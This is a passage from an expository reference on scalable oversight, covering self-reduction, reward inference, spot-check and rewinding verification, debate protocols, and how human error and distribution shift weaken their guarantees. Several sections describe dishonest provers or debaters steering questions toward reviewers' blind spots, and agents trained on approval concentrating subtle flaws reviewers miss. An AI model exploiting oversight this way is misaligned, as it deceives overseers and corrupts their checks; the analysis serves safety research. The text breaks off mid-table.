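For some functions, called *random self-reducible*, one can work out the answer to a question from the answers to other questions. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines a function f as random self-reducible if one can compute f at any chosen x from its values at other points, each uniformly distributed over the domain, in much less time than it takes to compute f directly.

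Random self-reduction can correct errors that persist however often the same question is repeated. For example, a program P that should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 100 might always be wrong at x = 37 and correct elsewhere. f(37) can still be found by drawing a random number r from 0 to 99 and computing P(37 + r) − P(r) modulo 100. With r = 25, P returns 34 for 62 and 75 for 25. The difference is −41, which is 59 modulo 100, the correct value, found without querying P at 37. Since r is random, 37 + r is random too, and each of the two queries has a 1% chance of hitting the faulty entry. An attempt therefore fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority of eleven attempts with fresh values of r is wrong about 3 times in 100 million.

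*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the property to work by Goldwasser and Micali in 1984. It traces the correctors, which turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability, to Blum and colleagues in 1993. For four decades, experts found such reductions by hand. The paper automates the search by running a program on random inputs, fitting candidate equations to the results, and formally verifying them.

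The reference distribution should be uniform, because the reduction's queries are uniform whatever x is. The error bound ε has to hold over that distribution, and it doesn't matter which question a debater picks. A developer could measure ε on uniformly drawn questions before a debate and rely on it afterwards. The tolerance for errors depends on the number of queries. With two queries per attempt, an attempt is right more often than not as long as ε is below one quarter. The general definition in *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (2020) allows the number of queries to grow with the input length n, and requires the share of wrong answers to be at most 1/nᵇ for some constant b.

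Low-degree polynomials are random self-reducible. If f is a polynomial of degree d over a finite field (a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), its values at d + 1 other points on a random line through x determine f(x). For d = 10 and an error rate of ε = 1%, an attempt needs eleven queries and fails at most 11% of the time.

Chen and colleagues use the same structure to check a prover with a single query to the oracle. The prover cryptographically commits to two polynomials: G, which encodes all of a computation's questions to the oracle, and F, which encodes the answers. It also proves that the computation accepts given those questions and answers. The verifier then draws a random field element u and tests whether F(u) = O(G(u)), where O is the oracle. If even one answer is false, F and O(G) are different polynomials, and two different polynomials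 of degree at most D agree at no more than D points. In a field with far more than D elements, they therefore differ almost everywhere, and a random u will almost certainly reveal the false answer.

For this to work, the oracle has to answer at every element of the field, including the many that encode no ordinary question. People can't do that. Suppose that two yes-or-no features describe a study, so there are four kinds of study and four answers. The standard polynomial through those answers has, at the point (2, 3), the value

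2·O(0,0) − 3·O(0,1) − 4·O(1,0) + 6·O(1,1).

"Question (2, 3)" means nothing to a rater. Computing its value would require collecting all four ordinary answers and adding them up with these weights, and an error in any of them would make the sum wrong. With thirty features, a single such query could require about a billion human answers. A database can replace the oracle more easily, since a computer can read all of its entries.

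Human judgement may also lack the necessary relations between questions. Whether a crossover trial is sound doesn't follow from whether some randomly chosen other studies are. Comparisons have a little more structure. A rater who wrongly ranks study A below study C might still rank A above a third study, B, and B above C. But this works only if B really lies between A and C, and then both new comparisons are closer than the original and probably harder. Some areas of judgement may have better reductions, but nobody can assume one without testing it on people.

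### Learning what people want from biased behaviour

Reward inference raises a similar problem. An AI system observes what people do and infers a reward function that represents what they want. The usual model of the person is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more probable. Errors in this model already depend on the input, since worse mistakes are less likely, but the model cannot represent a systematic bias.

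*Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that a person is Boltzmann rational. In one example, a simulated person in a grid of squares looks only a few steps ahead, so she goes to the reward at the bottom without seeing the one at the top. The learner infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, because otherwise she would be unlikely to go there. Across the simulated tasks, using the wrong model did much more harm than differences in the kind of irrationality did when the learner had the correct model.

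*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a negative and a positive result about whether a nearly correct model of people is enough to infer their rewards accurately. The learner chooses the reward parameters θ̃ that make the observed behaviour most likely under its assumed model of the person. The inference error is the distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ*. The paper measures the error in the model by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

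The negative result holds for any decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0. There is always a possible human whose behaviour is within ε of the model, in every state and for every reward, but who leads the learner to infer parameters whose squared distance from the truth is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is the one this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data can't explain the error. The construction changes her behaviour only at the exact actions observed. For example, if the dataset includes a steering angle of 12.37 degrees, adding a tall, narrow spike of probability there barely changes the distribution as a whole. An adversary who knows the dataset can therefore mislead the learner with a tiny deviation at the observed actions.

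The positive result rules out such spikes. Under both the true and the assumed model, the logarithm of each action's probability has to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, so that it curves downwards by at least some constant κ > 0. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true parameters are uniquely identifiable. Then, on average over the datasets that the person would generate,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)],

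where π* is her real behaviour and π̃ the assumed model. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared distance, which shrinks the bound on the distance itself by about 30%.

The divergence on the right is an average over the states the person visits under the true reward. An average is enough here, though not for the execution bound c, because concavity restricts how the errors can be arranged. The condition roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her more likely to choose vanilla. Whether people satisfy it is an empirical question. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases meet it, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails. In their experiments with grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, including with a bias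 derived from real human demonstrations.

Even then, the bound applies to the reward parameters, not to the AI system's performance. Hong and colleagues did not bound performance because, without knowing where the system will operate, one can't rule out environments where a small disagreement about the reward leads to a large difference in outcomes.

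## What can a protocol guarantee if an adversary places the errors?

In Hong and colleagues' negative result, a hypothetical person departs only slightly from the assumed model, but does so exactly where the departure misleads the learner most. Errors placed this way can also defeat an oversight protocol. For example, a conclusion might depend on whether the number of "yes" answers to a million leaf questions is even. One wrong answer would reverse it, so even an error bound of one in a million allows a false conclusion.

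An untrusted prover can exploit the same weakness by reporting every answer correctly except one. A verifier who checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers against the human oracle H has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Chen and colleagues give this intuition for a 2025 theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan. The theorem shows that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation with access to an oracle if the protocol must work for every oracle.

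A guarantee against adversarial error requires that the errors stay within a budget and that the computation give the same output wherever those errors fall.

### Spot-checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues model the computation as a circuit that sends ℓ questions to the oracle. The circuit is ε-robust if changing up to an ε-fraction of the answers never changes its output. The vote over 99 papers is robust for ε up to about 16% if 66 papers support the claim, but if only 50 do, changing one answer can flip the result.

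Robustness makes spot-checks effective. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 questions and is robust for ε = 5%, and the prover supplies a list of claimed answers. If the circuit's output on that list is false, more than 500 of the claimed answers must be false, so a randomly chosen one is false with probability above 5%. The chance that k random checks all miss is below 0.95ᵏ, which is 4.8% for k = 59. The verifier can therefore catch a false output more than 95% of the time by asking H 59 randomly chosen questions. The same number of checks is enough for a circuit with ten million questions and the same ε.

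This works only if the prover commits to its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise it could answer those few truthfully and lie about the rest. The prover also has to show that its list contains the questions that running the circuit would produce, because otherwise it could replace a damaging question with a harmless one.

In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. It later reveals the entries the verifier selects, with evidence that they match the fingerprint, and proves that the circuit gives the claimed output on the same list. The number of questions to H is proportional to 1/ε. The guarantee covers only provers that lack the computing power to break the cryptography. A second protocol is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. For a fixed ε, its verifier's machine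 time grows with the size of the circuit, but the number of human answers need not.

Error needs a more careful definition when a circuit chooses later questions based on earlier answers. If H wrongly calls a study a crossover trial, the review may then include a hundred questions that it would otherwise have skipped. Chen and colleagues count an answer as changed only if it is wrong for the question H was actually asked. The misclassification then counts as one error rather than 101, but the circuit is robust only if it still reaches the same output through the new questions. Their second protocol handles such a circuit level by level, and the number of human answers grows with the number of levels.

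### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* replaces the cryptographic fingerprint with control over the prover's machine. After the prover computes its list, the verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state and asks for one entry, then restores the snapshot before asking for another. The prover doesn't remember earlier requests, so it can't adjust one reply to fit another, and its replies are equivalent to entries from a list fixed in advance.

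This protocol is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can leave notes in storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. It requires the circuit to be robust only on the input under review, whereas Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input. A 66–33 vote therefore qualifies even if the same rule would produce a 50–49 vote on another claim.

A single run accepts a false output at most one third of the time and asks H roughly (ln 6)/ε questions, or 36 for ε = 5%. Three runs take 108 questions and reduce the risk to at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The simple calculation above needed only 59 questions because it ignored the ways a prover might cheat in the rest of the proof.

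After a one-time preparation for each circuit, the verifier's running time depends on the input and output lengths, on 1/ε, and only logarithmically on the circuit's size. The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

The paper tests the protocol on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with the six-pixel classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Each question is whether the classifier identifies a particular digit in one view of an image, and the circuit outputs "yes" if the answer is "yes" for more than half of the views. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million (2²⁶), the median number of questions the verifier asked stayed between 74 and 80, with a false acceptance risk of about one in a trillion. This is consistent with the median circuit being robust for ε of about 31%, because (1 − 0.31)⁷⁶ is less than one in a trillion.

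The time savings were smaller. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million views, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These ratios understate the benefit for human oversight, because each oracle answer in the experiment was a quick table lookup. If each answer took a person's time, the number of questions would matter far more.

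It was also an easy test. The researchers used the first 50 images for which the circuit with 256 views accepted the correct digit and was robust for ε of at least 1/8. As they point out, a verifier who wants to know the result of a majority vote could sample about as many views without a prover. The protocol becomes useful for circuits that do something more complicated with the answers than take a majority vote, and the experiment didn't test any of those.

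### One budget for two kinds of error

Chen and colleagues motivate robustness by arguing that, because human judgement is error-prone, a conclusion that changes with a few of the human answers is not very meaningful. In their theorems, however, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, and the false answers come from the prover. The same is true of the rewinding protocol, whose proof treats every answer from its classifier as true, although the classifier is right only 59.4% of the time on random pixels. If the classifier labelled most views of a certain 4 as a 9, an honest prover could prove that the circuit accepts "9", and the verifier would be right to accept the proof.

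Neither paper works out what happens if H is wrong on some of the circuit's questions. The following derivation is this reference's own, and it assumes that no question depends on an earlier answer. Let T be the list of correct answers to the circuit's ℓ questions, and suppose that any list that differs from T in at most εℓ places gives the right output. Suppose also that H is wrong on at most ε′ℓ of the questions, with ε′ below ε. Then:

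1. The circuit's output on H's answers is right, because H's list is within εℓ places of T.
2. A list that gives a wrong output differs from T in more than εℓ places. Since H's list differs from T in at most ε′ℓ places, the prover's list must differ from H's in more than (ε − ε′)ℓ places.

The verifier compares the prover's answers with H's, not with T, so it can find only the answers where the prover differs from H. The robustness available for spot-checks is therefore ε − ε′. In the worst case, the prover copies all of H's mistakes, which the verifier cannot detect, and adds just enough lies to reverse the output. With 10,000 questions and ε = 5%, a false output requires at least 501 wrong answers. If H is wrong on 400 questions and every mistake favours the prover, 101 lies are enough.

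The verifier now needs about 3/(ε − ε′) checks to catch a false output 95% of the time. The table shows the exact numbers for ε = 5%.

| Share of the circuit's questions that H gets wrong | Robustness left for spot-checks | Checks needed for 95% detection | Detection with only 59 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 4% | 74 | 91% |
| 2% | 3% | 99 | 83% |
| 3% | 2% | 149 | 70% |
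| 4% | 1% | 299 | 45% |

The last column shows what happens when a developer sets the number of checks on the assumption that H never errs. The output on H's answers is still right in every row, but the verifier becomes less able to catch a prover who lies about that output. Once H's error rate reaches 5%, this argument gives no protection against a dishonest prover, however many checks the verifier makes.

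Human error can also make honest provers fail. If H is wrong on 1% of questions, a prover that reports the correct answers passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). To be sure of passing, it has to predict H's mistakes and repeat them, so training would reward it for imitating human error, as in doubly-efficient debate.

The derivation can fail if questions depend on earlier answers. A lie early in the computation can change the later questions, and H may err more often on the new ones. The bound ε′ would have to hold for every set of questions that a dishonest prover could bring about.

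### Flaws that nobody can find

Spot-checks are of little use for an argument in which every step is necessary, because one false step makes the conclusion false. In debate, the opponent is supposed to point to that step. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this can fail even when both debaters know a false step exists. She called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can quickly show with the Miller–Rabin test that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one interval contains a factor. To find out which, he would have to factor x, which no known method can do in a reasonable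 time. He has to guess an interval, Alice divides it further, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide x. H answers that last question correctly, so more accurate human answers would not have stopped Alice from winning with a false claim.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He starts by estimating the probability that the original claim is true. The debate then proceeds in rounds:

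1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each combination of them is true.
3. Alice earns a reward that depends on how far Bob's earlier probability differs from the one his new estimates imply, and on whether she named the right direction before she saw them.
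4. Alice chooses the subclaim with which to continue. In the last round, H's answer takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Since she can't find the one estimate that is badly wrong, she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

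However, Bob can also use low probabilities against an honest argument. If Alice's argument depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true, Bob could give each a 99% chance of being true and, by treating them as independent, give the conclusion only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest Alice only if her argument is ρ-stable. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever z′ is a random list in which each answer differs from z with probability at most ε, z′ leads to a different conclusion with probability at most ρε.

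The condition fixes how often each answer may be wrong but leaves open how the errors occur together. An adversary can arrange for them to coincide in the most damaging way. For example, if two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, reversing the result means overturning a quarter of the supporting studies. An adversary who overturns a random quarter of them gives each supporting study an error probability of only 25% but reverses the result every time, so ρ = 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem.)

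If stability fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to win. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only known arguments for it are fragile, because it can't distinguish fragile arguments from obfuscated ones.

The guarantees are also limited. Bob's defence works only on average over the questions that debates start with, which follow a different distribution from the leaf questions that H answers. For ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256, while the last round alone can be worth as much as 1. The bound on the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, about a billion for q = 10, so the protocol is practical only for arguments with few subclaims per step.

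Whenever Alice bets against Bob's final estimate, a wrong answer from H changes her reward by exactly 1. An honest Alice's expected reward is small, so it may no longer be positive if this happens in more than one debate in 256.

### How sensitive an argument may be

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. It relies on a measure from the theory of query complexity called fractional block sensitivity, which they also write ρ. Suppose Alice has claimed an answer to each subclaim. A *sensitive block* B is any set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were reversed together, would change the conclusion. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity:

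ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob selects subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, in proportion to its weight tᵢ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would change the conclusion. That block has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob selects one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. He can do this without knowing which answers are false, as long as he knows how the conclusion depends on them.

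For a vote in which 66 of 99 papers support the claim, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the supporting papers. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. As the table shows, ρ depends on both the answers Alice claims and the rule that combines them.

| Rule and claimed answers | ρ | Chance of selecting a false answer if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
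| All 99 steps must hold, and all are said to hold | 99 | at least 1% |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | at least 2% |
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 in favour | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority vote, 99 of 99 in favour | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| All 99 steps must hold, and exactly one is said to fail | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, Alice argues that a proof is invalid because of one particular step, and Bob only has to check that step. The first row has the same rule but the highest sensitivity, because a flaw in any of the 99 steps would change the conclusion. In general, if n steps must all hold and Alice says they do, ρ = n.

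The earlier definition of robustness corresponds to equal weights. Li and colleagues note that an ε-robust circuit has fractional block sensitivity at most 1/ε. Unequal weights can give a better guarantee. In the vote with 66 papers in favour, a uniformly random check finds a false answer with probability at least 17/99, or 17%. If Bob ignores the papers that Alice already counts against the claim, this minimum rises to 26%.

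In a debate with d levels, Alice has to keep the sensitivity of every step below an agreed limit ρ, or she loses immediately. Bob selects a subclaim as above, Alice breaks it down in turn, and after d levels H judges the one that remains. A false answer survives each level with probability at least 1/ρ, so the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least

ρ^(−d).

With three levels and 99 subclaims at each step, the full tree has 970,299 leaves. For ρ = 4, a single run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64.

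This guarantee applies to every individual claim, whereas prover-estimator debate gives one only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, but in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

The protocol rejects Alice's argument for the false claim about x. Her argument requires every interval to be free of factors, so its sensitivity equals the number of intervals, which exceeds any reasonable limit. She would lose with that argument even if x were prime, but a more robust argument exists for primes. The Miller–Rabin test checks x against other numbers, called bases. If x is composite, at least three quarters of the possible bases reveal it, and if x is prime, none does. Alice can therefore claim that x passes for every base and let the majority decide, which brings ρ down to about 2. An honest debater needs only one robust argument,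 but some claims may have none.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. Suppose that every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and that all the leaf questions are different. Then a verifier needs at least (1 − 2β)ρ^d of H's answers to give the right result with probability at least 1 − β, whatever those answers are. This holds even if the verifier can see the entire tree and an honest Bob helps it. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and β = 5%, the minimum is 58 answers.

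The proof uses an adversary who knows the verifier's strategy. If the verifier asks m questions, there is a set of leaves whose answers can reverse the conclusion, but the verifier has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. The adversary reverses H's answers on only those leaves. Unless m is close to ρ^d, the verifier will usually get the same answers and reach the same verdict, although the right verdict has changed. To get past this limit, a protocol would need information about human judgement that H's answers to individual questions don't provide.

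### What human mistakes cost an honest debater

An honest Alice wins every run of this protocol, but the proof assumes that H agrees with her about the last subclaim. The calculations in the rest of this section cover what happens when H sometimes disagrees, and they are again this reference's own.

If ρ = 4 and d = 3, one run exposes a false claim with a probability of only 1/64, so the verifier has to repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice loses any run. Reaching 95% detection takes 191 runs, because (63/64)¹⁹¹ is just below 5%. An honest Alice then has to win all 191. If H errs on the last subclaim with probability e, she wins them all with probability (1 − e)¹⁹¹, which is at least 95% only if e is below about 0.03%. With an error rate of 1%, the verifier would accept her true claim only 15% of the time.

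She could try to predict H's answers and report those instead of the truth. But if the limit is ρ = 4 and H wrongly rejects just one of her 66 supporting papers, she has to report 65, which raises the sensitivity to 65/16, or 4.06, and she loses for exceeding the limit. Under a higher limit, H's mistakes could change the conclusion. An adversary who places them can overturn 17 top-level subclaims by overturning 17 subclaims under each, and 17 leaves under each of those. That takes 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers, or 0.5% of the leaves.

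The verifier can relax the demand on H by forgiving a few losses. Forgiveness makes false claims harder to detect, so more runs are needed. H's mistakes can also help a dishonest Alice, since H may uphold the very subclaim that would have exposed her. In the worst case, all of the mistakes do this when her claim is false, and all of them count against her when it is true. She then loses a run with probability

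- at most e, if her claim is true;
- at least 1/64 − e, if her claim is false.

For e = 0.1%, these rates are 0.1% and 1.46%. A verifier that runs the debate 323 times and allows one loss accepts true claims at least 95% of the time and false ones at most 5% of the time. This makes the tolerable human error rate almost four times as high as before but requires 69% more runs. For e = 0.5%, the verifier needs about 2,600 runs and has to allow up to 19 losses.

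At e = 1/128, or 0.78%, the two rates are equal, so no threshold can separate true claims from false ones. In general, the limit is 1/(2ρ^d). For ρ = 4, it is 12.5% with one level, 3.1% with two and 0.05% with five. Each additional level lets the debate cover a much larger argument but divides the tolerable rate of adversarial error by ρ.

Random errors are far less harmful. If H gives the wrong answer with probability e regardless of the last subclaim, an honest Alice loses with probability e and a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least e + (1 − 2e)/64, which is higher whenever e is below one half. At e = 10%, these rates are 10% and 11.25%, and a verifier could tell them apart with roughly 6,600 runs. The protocol can therefore tolerate a 10% rate of random errors, but it has no guarantee at a 1% rate if the errors fall in the worst places.

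These figures also depend on how each run reaches its last question. The rate e weights each leaf by the probability that Bob's prescribed random choices select it, so a mistake on a leaf he rarely reaches adds little to e. If a dishonest Bob can choose the subclaims himself, he can steer every run to a leaf that H always misjudges and defeat an honest Alice each time, unless she can challenge H's answer, as Irving has proposed. To prevent this, trusted software could make the random choices for Bob, since they require only the weights and a source of random numbers.

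## Should errors be counted over natural questions or over the protocol's own?

In the calculations above, e was H's error rate on the leaves that the protocol's choices reach. A developer is more likely to start with a different number, such as how often reviewers err on the studies they see in an ordinary year. How useful that number is for estimating e depends on how much the two sets of questions differ.

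In a post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Irving explains why an error bound over the natural distribution (everyday questions) may not hold over the induced distribution (the questions that trained debaters put to people). Debaters might concentrate on "some alien distribution of questions" that falls mostly within the ε-fraction of natural questions that people get wrong. People could then satisfy G over natural questions and still be wrong about most of the questions debaters ask them.

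For example, if reviewers misjudge only crossover trials, a dishonest debater can defeat them by steering every dispute to a crossover trial, however rare such trials are in ordinary work. The debater only has to learn that it tends to win these disputes, not why reviewers get them wrong.

### Which distribution can a developer observe?

A developer can run the trained debaters and record the questions H receives from them. Irving concludes that we always know the induced distribution but may not know the natural one. Nobody records all the questions people normally receive, and their distribution would depend on which people and what kind of work we mean. But knowing the questions doesn't tell us which ones H gets wrong, so G remains an assumption under either distribution.

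The induced distribution also changes. If the developer teaches the raters to judge crossover trials correctly, debaters that used to win on those trials will shift to exploiting another weakness, and the old error record will no longer reflect the questions H is asked. An error rate over induced questions therefore applies only to the raters and debaters as they were when it was measured.

It also supports a narrower claim than the theorems make. Soundness has to hold whatever the dishonest debater does, but the record only shows what one trained pair did. A debater that behaves differently after deployment can lead to questions that aren't in the record. To cover every debater, a developer would need an error bound for every distribution a debater could produce, which is as demanding as the execution bound c in the conference-schedule example.

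### How far an error rate carries over

An error rate over natural questions still limits the error rate in a debate if the two distributions aren't too different. Let ν be the distribution of the questions that the protocol asks, and suppose that it asks no question more than C times as often as μ does, so that ν(x) ≤ C·μ(x) for every x. Let W be the set of questions that H gets wrong, with μ(W) ≤ ε. Then

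ν(W) = Σ_{x∈W} ν(x) ≤ Σ_{x∈W} C·μ(x) = C·μ(W) ≤ Cε.

H's error rate in the protocol is therefore at most Cε. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If μ(W) = ε and Cε ≤ 1, a protocol can give each question in W exactly C times its probability under μ and lower the probability of the remaining questions, which makes the error rate equal to Cε.

| Largest increase in frequency, C | Natural error rate 1% | Natural error rate 0.1% | Natural error rate 0.01% |
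|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 10% |

The reviewer who erred on 0.2% of plain cases and 40% of subtle ones had an error rate of about 1%. When the share of subtle cases rose from 2% to half, C was 25, so the bound was 25%, while her actual error rate was 20%. The bound was slightly too high because a few of her errors were on plain cases. If errors are equally likely on every question, changing the questions doesn't affect the error rate, so the bound is far too high.

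For the debate with ρ = 4 and three levels, adversarial errors removed any guarantee once H got 0.78% of the final questions wrong. If C is 50, the error rate over natural questions has to be below 0.016%, or about one in 6,400, to keep a guarantee. It is hard to imagine people being that accurate on questions about the quality of studies.

C is infinite if the protocol asks even one question that never occurs under μ. A developer can account for a few such questions separately. If they make up a share η of what the protocol asks, and every other question is at most C times as frequent as under μ, the error rate is at most Cε + η. With ε = 0.1%, C = 20 and η = 3%, this bound is 5%.

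A worse difficulty is that the exact wording of any particular long question has almost no chance of occurring in ordinary work, so C is astronomically large for any debate if we count exact wordings. If we instead count types of question, such as "questions about control groups", C may be moderate, but the bound then needs the extra assumption that, within each type, H errs no more often on the protocol's questions than on natural ones. A debater who controls the wording can break that assumption without changing how often each type occurs, as the prover in the conference-schedule example could by mixing time zones.

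Random choices by trusted software help, but they don't fix C on their own. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob picks subclaims at random according to their weights. For a vote in which 66 of 99 papers support the claim, he picks each supporting paper with probability 1/66. A uniform choice among all 99 would pick it with probability 1/99, so C is 1.5. If the argument has this form at all three levels, C is 1.5³, or about 3.4, relative to a uniform choice among the leaves.

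Alice can raise C to its maximum, though. If she argues that a proof is invalid because of one particular step out of 99, Bob always checks that step. If she names one step at each of three levels, every run ends at the same leaf, and C is 99³ = 970,299. She can then win with a false claim if H misjudges that one leaf. She also chooses how to divide the argument, which determines which questions become leaves. Even a C of 3.4 therefore relates the final questions only to her own tree, not to natural questions.

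### Between random and worst-case questions

In computer science, smoothed analysis studies adversaries with a limited C. It began as a way to explain algorithms such as the simplex method for linear programming, which runs quickly in practice but takes exponential time on a few contrived inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a model in which an adversary chooses the input and random noise then changes it slightly. An algorithm that fails only on very rare inputs will usually succeed in this model, because the adversary can't control the final input precisely enough to hit one of them.

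*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses a later version, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution from which the input is drawn. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives every set of inputs at most 1/σ times the probability that the uniform distribution gives it. In the notation above, μ is uniform and C is 1/σ. If σ = 1, the adversary must choose questions uniformly at random. As σ approaches zero, it can come closer to choosing the single worst question.

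They also prove that every σ-smooth distribution on n questions is a mixture of uniform distributions over sets of at least σn questions. The worst opponent can therefore choose uniformly from one such set. If there are 10,000 questions and C is 50, the set must contain at least 200 of them. If H is wrong on 100 questions, the opponent can include all of those but must add 100 that H gets right, so H errs half the time. If C is 100, the set can consist of only the 100 questions that H gets wrong, so H always errs.

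The opponent may also adapt, for example by choosing each distribution after seeing H's earlier answers. Haghtalab and colleagues note that this doesn't raise the expected number of hits on a fixed set. Over T questions, H is expected to be wrong at most Tε/σ times if each distribution is σ-smooth given what came before. This bound requires the set of questions H gets wrong to stay fixed. If a long debate tires or persuades the rater, she may begin to err on questions she would have answered correctly at the start.

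A model that keeps learning can cope with a much larger C than a fixed human oracle can. Haghtalab and colleagues bound the regret of a learner that predicts an answer to each question and then sees the recorded answer. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in its class. The main term of the bound is roughly proportional to √(T·d·ln(1/σ)), where the VC dimension d measures how flexible the class of rules is. When C rises from 50 to 1,000, this term grows by about a third, while the bound on a fixed oracle's errors grows twentyfold. Some smoothness is essential, because no learner can succeed against an unrestricted adversary, even with rules as simple as "yes to every number above some threshold".

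This is encouraging for a model that stands in for people, if the developer keeps training it on the questions debaters currently ask. But the bound covers only the model's departures from the recorded answers, not misconceptions the model learns from people.

Natural questions aren't uniformly distributed, so these results need to be extended to other distributions. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), which uses the same definition, remarks that its results extend to any *known* base distribution. The transfer bound requires only that C and ε be correct, but a developer would probably need to know a good deal about μ to establish either.

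### Choosing among many candidates

No debater has to be clever, or know anything about H, for errors to become concentrated. Suppose a generator submits flawed research plans to a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of them, independently for each plan. The chance that at least one of 100 plans gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 300 flawed plans, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one is 95%. She is still 99% accurate on the plans she reads, but if the generator stops at the first acceptance and the developer carries out that plan, her accuracy on the accepted plan is zero. By trying repeatedly, the generator has turned a 1% error rate per plan into a 95% failure rate per project.

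A limit on attempts would help. If the developer allows five, the chance of accepting a flawed plan is 4.9%. A second reviewer would also help if her errors are independent of the first one's, because the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would then be only about 1%. If she has the same blind spots, that chance stays at 63%.

If someone draws n questions from μ and picks one by any rule, the chance of picking x is at most the chance that x is among the n, which is at most n·μ(x). So C is at most n. For n = 100 and ε = 1%, the transfer bound is 100%, while the exact figure is 63%.

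A designer can use this to limit a debater's influence. If trusted software draws 20 questions from μ and the debater must choose one of them, H errs on the chosen question at most about 18% of the time when ε is 1%, however well the debater knows H's weaknesses. But the 20 questions also have to help settle the dispute, and questions drawn from everyday work seldom do.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a rough converse, using a method called coupling. One can generate a σ-smooth opponent's question together with k uniformly random ones so that it is among the k with probability at least 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. For C = 50 and k = 228, this bound is 99%, so an opponent who can raise frequencies fiftyfold is hardly more dangerous than one who picks from 228 random questions. If the opponent asks twenty questions in a row and sees the earlier answers before choosing each one, 377 random questions per step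 are enough to include all twenty with the same probability.

### Training on what reviewers accept

Training has a similar effect, but a lasting one, because it changes the model. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do alignment research while people review the results. Because developers train these agents partly on human approval, Bowkis and colleagues argue, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. On a task where human judgement is systematically flawed, training on approval rewards an error that looks right as much as a correct result.

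A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. At first, half of an agent's outputs are sound, 49% are obviously flawed and 1% are subtly flawed. The reviewer accepts all of the sound outputs, 1% of the obviously flawed ones and half of the subtly flawed ones. In each round, the developer trains the agent to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as in the accepted outputs.

| Stage | Outputs with a flaw | Share of the flaws that are subtle | Share of flawed outputs the reviewer accepts |
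|---|---|---|---|
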